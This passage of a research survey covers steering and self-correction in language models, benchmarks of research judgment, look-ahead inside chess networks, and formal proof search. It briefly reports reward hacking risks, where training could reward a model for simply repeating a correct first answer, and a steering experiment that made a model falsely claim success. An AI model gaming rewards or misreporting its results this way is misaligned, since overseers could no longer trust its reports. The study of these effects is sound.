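At the model's usual accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would be wrong without steering, so even the best of these settings corrected few of them. None of the 236 combinations of direction, strength and position consistently improved the answers, and steering at several points in the search mostly made them worse. Steering did make searches longer or shorter and change how often the model returned to earlier states. The tests were too small to rule out a gain of one or two percentage points, and the researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 puzzles per setting.

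Lee and colleagues had more success with steering, but they were changing the model's judgment of whether it had solved the puzzle. In a few examples, adding their probe's direction made the model claim success when it had reached 52 and the target was 46. A direction that means "this is correct" can produce such a false claim, but it doesn't contain the information that 2 × 3 is a better first move than 3 + 7. Kirin, who also failed to improve answers by steering, compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering seven models of up to 7 billion parameters corrected no false statements in any of 42 configurations.

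Other experiments have improved accuracy, so the negative results don't hold for every model and method. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering with correctness probes raised accuracy by an average of 14 percent on published benchmarks. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction changed how often models answered correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while random directions did not. That experiment used crude scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference answers than with the incorrect ones.

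Two studies of multi-step reasoning adapted the steering to the stage the model had reached. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) used a different direction for each phase of a solution and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K from 79.3 to 84.6 percent. The steering corrected 38.7 percent of the wrong answers and made 3.3 percent of the right ones wrong. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) intervened only when the activations strayed too far from the typical path of correct solutions, which raised accuracy on six-step problems from 75.4 to 83.0 percent. School word problems often follow familiar patterns, so the typical path of a correct solution may be a useful guide to the next step. In Countdown, two puzzles with slightly different targets can require quite different moves, which may be why Nwadike and colleagues found no direction that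 helped across puzzles.

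## Reviewing an answer without an outside checker

Zhang and colleagues needed a probe and an outside program to stop a model at a good answer. A simpler method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this usually made the answers of the models of that time worse, though several research groups had already reported that it worked.

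In their test, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. In a second round, it reviewed the new answer and answered once more. Nobody told the model whether it had been right. The questions came from GSM8K, the school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions from each set, and the other models answered 200 from each.

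| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these drops are tiny. GPT-4-Turbo's final score is only three questions below its first. But every change was a drop, and no wording of the review request that the researchers tried raised a score above that of the first answers. The wording did affect the size of the drop. On GSM8K, Llama 2 fell to 43.5 percent when asked to report any serious problems, and to 58 percent when asked to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking a model to review its answer makes it more likely to change it.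 The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so GPT-3.5 had plausible alternatives to switch to.

The earlier successes had depended on the answer key. Researchers had compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Random guessing would do nearly as well. Each question has five options, so picking at random among the untried ones would correct half of the wrong answers within two more tries, raising the score to 87.9 percent.

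Huang and colleagues found other flaws in the evidence for self-correction. In one popular method, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produced nine responses over two rounds of debate and scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, but a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2 percent. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised scores on a writing task with fixed requirements from 44 to 67 percent, but part of that gain came from the review prompt, which explained the task better than the original prompt did. When the original prompt included full instructions, first drafts scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

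### When a review helps

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after the review is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

The review helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than as, which means

f / s > a / (1 − a)

At 80 percent initial accuracy, the right side is 4. A review that fixes 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones leaves accuracy unchanged, because it gains 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percentage points, and loses 0.80 × 0.05, also 4 points.

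The requirement gets stricter as the model improves. GPT-4 started with 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right (95.5 percent), so to raise its score, its reviews had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. It ended with 13 fewer right answers. At that level of accuracy, a reviewer could be considerably better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones and still lower the score, so a falling score doesn't prove that a model lacks this ability. Huang and colleagues go further than their results justify when they conclude that language models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", although GPT-3.5 did spoil more GSM8K answers than it fixed.

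An answer key helps because it prevents right answers from being changed to wrong ones, so any mistake the model fixes improves its accuracy. Without a key, a model can limit how often it spoils right answers by changing an answer only when there is strong evidence of a mistake.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to train models directly to review their own answers. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on attempts that span several turns, so the model practises revising what it wrote. If training rewards only the last answer, a model can get the reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating itself, so training may raise accuracy without making the model any better at review. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) accept that developers can train self-correction, but ask how much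 of what a model learns is only to write as if it were reflecting.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model corrects an error in its own answer as well as it corrects the same error in a user's text. Tsui calls it a "self-correction blind spot" when the model corrects only the user's text. A model with this blind spot has the knowledge to fix the mistake but tends not to look for it in its own work. The same network processes both texts, so the architecture can't be preventing the correction. Training text is a more likely cause. Teachers often correct other people's mistakes in writing, but authors usually remove their own before publishing, so the training text contains few examples of writers making an error and then correcting it.

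### Changes of mind in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models write phrases such as "wait, let's re-evaluate", and developers have presented these as signs of insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether such changes of mind lead to better answers. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They saved copies of the models during training and collected more than a million attempts. They then used GPT-4o to label whether each attempt switched strategy partway through. Its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

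| Model | Task | Attempts with a switch | Accuracy without a switch | Accuracy with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

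The paper also pools the three tasks for the smallest model and reports 2.57 percent accuracy in attempts with a switch and 16.44 percent in attempts without one. That comparison is misleading because about 83 percent of the switches occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a switch. The mathematics results are more informative, though some of the gap there arises because models switch more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The direction of the crossword gap varies between parts of the paper, and there were few switches.

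Even the remaining 8 points don't show that switching does harm, because a model may switch when an attempt is already going badly and would probably have failed anyway. To measure the effect of the switch itself, someone would have to compare continuations from the same point with and without it. The switches were, however, too rare for spontaneous changes of mind to account for much of these models' success.

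The results may not carry over to stronger reasoning models. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics only from 31 to 35 percent, so it had hardly become a reasoning model. The paper includes DeepSeek R1, but the figures for it are hard to interpret. R1 switched in 4.96 percent of its attempts according to a table, but in 0.25 percent or less according to the text. R1 also scored only 54 percent without a switch, although a much smaller model distilled from it reached 88.6 percent on competition problems in Zhang and colleagues' test.

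d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then forced the smallest model to reconsider. They ran it a second time with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts at 500 problems, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

By these counts, the model fixed 23 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 23 percent of its right ones. Under the break-even rule, f/s has to exceed only 0.48 at 32 percent accuracy, so equal rates gave a clear gain. A model with the same two rates that started at 80 percent accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points. Different starting accuracies may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Huang and colleagues'.

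In mathematics, the cue did more than give the model another try, since there were more than twice as many wins as losses. A fresh sample from the same model would have produced about as many wins as losses, as happened in the crosswords (5,380 wins and 5,004 losses). But the cue also told the model to work step by step, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reconsidering.

The gains were larger when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer:

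H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Forced reconsideration helped most in the 20 percent of attempts with the highest entropy. Spontaneous switches weren't reliably helpful even in those attempts. So the model's output probabilities contained some information about when a review was worthwhile, but an outside program had to act on it.

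### Knowing exactly what is wrong

A reviewer has to find an error and then repair it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested repair alone by giving 19 models complete and correct feedback. The models had to write text that met precise rules, and after each draft a program listed every remaining violation, such as a text having 112 words when it needed 100, so the model should remove 12. Each model could revise up to eight times, but the process stopped at the first draft that met all the rules, so a correct draft was never revised.

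The length tasks also required certain words or phrases to stay in the text. The word tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular places. The combined tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

| Model | Length | Words | Combined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
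| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Size explains only part of the difference in results, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat a Qwen model four times as large. Worse starting drafts don't fully explain the weaker models' failures either. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, all written by GLM-4, Llama succeeded on 85.4 percent and GLM-4 on 8.3 percent.

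Jiang and colleagues gave models the same text and varied only how many words they asked them to add or remove. One Qwen3 model typically left the length unchanged for every request they tried between removing 10 words and adding 20. Another, Qwen3 32B, could cut too much when asked to shorten the text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the requested changes. In Qwen3 8B, it led to fewer edits that moved the text further from the requested length, but more that left the length unchanged.

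Failed runs often returned to a draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one. Models that had already repeated themselves were much less likely to succeed later. Removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and feedback changed how often a model broke out of the repetition, but didn't reliably improve its final success, so the old drafts in the context don't fully explain the failures.

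So a weak model can fail to correct itself even when told exactly what the error is. Kambhampati's group saw something similar in planning, where a validator's feedback led to few corrected plans in Mystery Blocksworld. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved almost every case here, so it is hard to argue that language models in general cannot revise toward a target. However, these rules are easy to state and count, and a model that can follow them may still struggle with feedback such as "this argument is weak".

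### Judging research proposals

Most professional work has no answer key or program that lists the mistakes. Often the only available standard is the judgment of experts, who disagree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as what research could reveal attack strategies that existing tests miss. Ten researchers, four per question, scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before discussion, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments a researcher was strongly confident in. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgments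 in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They put human accuracy on these pairs at 77 percent. They took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose judgment set the label, and checked how often the higher-scoring proposal was the one the label favored. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures measure agreement between experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which leads to better research.

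The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 percent of the time. The lowest scored about 41 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, although they were then among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even the best score could be due to luck. If 19 models made consistent judgments unrelated to the labels, the highest score would be about 60 percent on average.

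Some details suggest that Fable 5 had a real but limited ability. It scored 48 percent with little reasoning and 60 percent with the maximum, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the more direct answer, although they were instructed not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, so they aren't independent confirmation.

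Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A consistent taste shouldn't depend on order, so the low scores may not just reflect reasonable tastes that differ from those of the ten researchers. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens. The benchmark may therefore measure first impressions more than careful review, and someone who spent a day on each proposal might disagree with the labels.

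In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers that the same community published in 2026. The models were better at finding the directions a community would work on than at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts compared the proposals with the human papers without knowing which was which, the proposals came closest in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which counts against the possibility that these were good ideas researchers had overlooked.

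### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on the work its own staff do. In the first round, six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks required them to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the points on the grading scheme.

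A month later, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

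In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the most important findings and tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In terms of the break-even rule, a reviewer with that preference spoils few good drafts but also fixes few bad ones. This is almost the opposite of GPT-3.5's behaviour in 2023, when it often abandoned a right answer after being asked to review it.

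Employees' standards are harder to meet than those of most benchmarks, and 11 tasks from one organization are a small sample. Models have improved faster where the result is easy to check. In the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart report that the best models struggled to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire, but within six months were winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

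## Chess: looking ahead inside the network and searching outside it

Chess has fixed rules for deciding who has won, which comparisons of research proposals lack. A program can also use these rules to test a move by working through what could follow it. A chess network can play with or without this search, so researchers can separately measure how well it judges a position and how much the search adds.

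### Policy, value and tree search

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same ideas. Both use a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates how the game will end, expressed here as White's chance of winning, from 0 to 1. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to decide which continuations to examine.

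Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give a position where a search is useful. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has no other reply, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Suppose that a network's policy gives the knight move a probability of 0.20 and a quiet move 0.80. Its value is 0.55 for every position after the quiet move, but only 0.30 after the knight move and again after the capture, because White has lost a piece. (These numbers are invented.)

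Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score,

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value that earlier simulations found through that move, P is its policy probability, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c, here 1, sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the average of every move along the way. On Black's turns it reverses the values, since Black wants White to lose.

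| Simulations so far | Visits (quiet, knight) | Average value (quiet, knight) | Score (quiet, knight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.30 | 1.12, 0.44 |
| 19 | 18, 1 | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.734, 0.736 |
| 35 | 33, 2 | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.689, 0.694 |
| 36 | 33, 3 | 0.55, 0.53 | 0.69, 0.83 |
| 100 | 33, 67 | 0.55, 0.98 | 0.79, 1.01 |

At first the search follows the quiet move. The second term of that move's score shrinks as its visits add up, so simulation 20 returns to the knight move and gets as far as the capture. Simulation 36 goes one step further and reaches the mate, which counts as 1. Every later simulation follows the knight move, and the engine plays it because it has the most visits.

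The policy gave the move a probability of 20 percent, and after the search the move had 67 percent of the visits. Leela's developers train the policy to match these visit shares, so the network learns to produce in one forward pass a result that took the search many passes.

### How strong a network is without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate the judgements of a chess engine that searches ahead. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion estimates. The 270-million-parameter transformer learned to predict the estimate from a text description of the position and one move. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the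 move with the highest prediction, without generating any later positions.

The table shows ratings from a tournament between the programs. A player rated d points above its opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, so a player with a 566-point rating lead should score about 96 percent of them.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
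| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search. Only about 1 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

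They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers, 80 percent with eight and 81 percent with sixteen, then stopped improving. We would expect this if the network works out its answer in stages, although a four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one.

The transformer had trouble finishing games from winning positions. In one position it could force mate in three moves or in five. Stockfish estimates a 100 percent chance of winning for any forced mate, so the training data didn't favor the faster one. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. A network can therefore judge its chances almost perfectly and still fail to make progress toward the win. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever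 the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The transformer's playing-strength ratings thus reflect a little outside search.

A better design can reduce the computation a chess transformer needs. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how attention represents positions on the board, and their model matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with one-thirtieth of the computation.

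A searchless network plays less well when the starting position or rules change. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best move and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of a search engine. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, although about 96 percent of its moves were legal. The network had learned rules that apply on unfamiliar boards, but much of its strategy was specific to ordinary chess.

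Against Lichess players, the model's rating was about the same at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, while an engine searches both games the same way.

### Traces of future moves inside Leela

A chess network that plays well without search could be applying many rules of thumb about the current position, or it could be looking ahead to later moves internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of lookahead in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers. The network handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a token, so researchers can examine the activations on a particular square. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move in the knight example is the third.

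The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece added or moved, on which Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. A drop in the probability of the correct move would show that the network was using information stored there. They measured the drop in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

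In the knight example, the early layers were most sensitive at h6, the square where the two boards differed. The middle layers were most sensitive at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The late layers were most sensitive at g6, the square of the knight move itself. The same pattern held across the puzzles. Altering the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Altering the most sensitive square not involved in these moves or in the difference between the boards lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

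One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's future square. Blocking the heads that matched the piece being moved lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles used in this test, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the most convincing of the tests, because a rule of thumb about the current board would be unlikely to depend on what a rook could do from a square it hasn't reached.

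Finally, a probe given the first move identified the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela uses a representation of a later move to choose the current one. However, the tests used only difficult puzzles that Leela had solved. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

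*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, but how much it mattered depended on which moves shared a square. The signal for the seventh move was faint, and Cruz considers that move close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head that Jenner and colleagues found was more important in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in other lines.

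Cruz also found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network compares the two lines. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The interventions show that the network takes later moves into account in either case, but the distinction matters for how far this ability would extend to unfamiliar positions.

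### When the last layers replace a correct move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can compute a winning move and then not play it. They converted the activations at each earlier layer into move probabilities, skipping the contributions of the later layers. In many puzzles, the right move had the highest probability at some middle layer, but a different move did in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

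In 87 percent of these positions the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent Leela's policy chose a quiet move instead. In 97 percent, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's move.

A middle layer might arrive at a sacrifice by luck, since the early layers favour captures and checks in general. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. So the network was looking ahead in at least many of the forgotten puzzles.

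The researchers suspected the cause was a learned preference for safe play, which grew stronger in the late layers. They calculated a direction in the activations that made the network put less weight on guarding against the opponent's threats. Steering along it near the end of the network recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

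With the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain must come from making the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The late layers are also not harmful overall, since playing the moves read from the second-to-last layer gave a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

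Sandmann and colleagues then ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93 percent of the search's visits went to the solution, so if these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained toward the right move. They attribute the failure to the network applying a pattern that works in ordinary positions to rare ones where it is wrong. The complete engine also solved the forgotten puzzles when given enough search.

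*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar lapse in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, which is protected by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The researchers broke the network's computation into many small features and changed them one at a time.

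One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7, because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. When the researchers copied this feature onto h7, as if the rook did defend it, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent. The drop makes sense, because the move wouldn't be mate if the king or another defender could recapture.

In a second intervention, switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6 percent. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Their tests of the intermediate steps changed the move probabilities by only two to four percentage points, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Across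 many positions, the features most important to the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7 percent, which suggests that it evaluates rival moves largely in parallel.

### Search by a program and search written as text

A language model can also search in its written output. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tests this method, called internal search, as well as external search. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible moves before naming its move. In external search, a separate program builds the tree and calls the model for each new position.

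Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini, but they trained it only on board games recorded as text. Given a position, it can list the legal moves with an estimated value for each, and it can write the position that follows a move, so the search program didn't need a chess engine to supply the rules. The model wrote the next position correctly 99.6 percent of the time even on randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play. Schultz and colleagues also trained it to name the engine's preferred move, which let it finish games it was already winning without Stockfish's help.

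| External search, simulations per move | Estimated rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The 286-point gain corresponds to a score of about 84 percent against the version without search. Rating differences are more meaningful here than the ratings, because the scale comes from fast games and a search that takes twelve minutes per move would be far too slow for those games.

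To teach the model internal search, the researchers trained it further on written-out search trees. The trees use minimax, which scores a move by its value after the opponent's best reply. Suppose move A initially scores 0.60 and move B scores 0.50. If the opponent's possible replies to A leave values of 0.58 and 0.30, and the replies to B leave 0.50 and 0.47, then A is worth 0.30 and B is worth 0.47, so the model should choose B.

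They tested trees up to four moves wide and two levels deep. Playing strength increased with the number of tokens the model wrote, although they report this gain only as a curve. In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest, wrote out the replies, and then switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model had learned this procedure from examples, but it applied the procedure to a position and changed its choice when the first one turned out to be worse. This meets the second requirement of goal-directed reasoning within a single piece of generated text.

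The two gains aren't directly comparable. External search used up to 2,000 simulations, while internal search used a single call and a much smaller tree. The researchers also stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

### What carries over to general language models

The chess result that applies most directly to language models is that a transformer can represent a move several turns ahead and use it to choose the current one within a single forward pass. Leela's look-ahead arose from training on the results of searches, without anyone designing it. This is evidence against the view that a network trained to predict moves can only match surface patterns. But Leela receives the whole board as input, and every square can attend to every other. A language model has to keep track of a situation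 through text, with each token attending only to earlier ones, so the chess results don't show that a given language model looks ahead.

General models learn some chess from text. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, was rated 1755 against other programs and solved two thirds of the puzzles.

Language models may also compute correct answers and then discard them. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer can be read from a language model's middle layers, but the final output follows false examples in the prompt or agrees with the user instead. If so, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the network never computed the right one. It is an open question whether this also happens in mathematical reasoning.

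They also compare Leela's training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since both teach a network to favour what a search found to work. But Leela's search can correct its policy during a single decision. In the knight example, the search shifted most of its visits to a move that the policy had given a probability of 20 percent. Independently sampled chains would keep trying that move about one time in five, however well it turned out, until training changed the model.

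Chess also provides a much better training signal than most uses of language. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and Stockfish can score any position, which gave Ruoss and colleagues their 15 billion labels. The model built by Schultz and colleagues depended on similar labels and can't hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues expect a larger model could combine the two abilities, but they don't know how to build a value function for general conversation. Without one, a search program could still generate many continuations of an essay or a business plan, but it would have no reliable way to decide which to explore further.

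## Mathematical proof: search with a checker

Like chess, mathematical proof has exact rules, and a program can check a proof step by step if someone writes it in a formal language. Most AI work on proofs uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. For example, in Lean, a number a is even if a = r + r for some whole number r. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from a = r + r and b = s + s, and has to supply a number t for which a + b = t + t.

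| Proposed step | Does Lean allow it? | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the proof finished | No | Everything |
| Choose t = r | Yes | a + b = r + r |
| Go back and choose t = r + s | Yes | a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) |
| Substitute for a and b, then rearrange | Yes | Nothing |

Lean accepts t = r, even though what remains to be proved is then false unless b is 0. Lean can confirm that a proof is complete, but it doesn't measure progress toward one. An AI prover therefore repeatedly proposes a step or a whole proof, reads Lean's list of what is still unproved or wrong, and revises.

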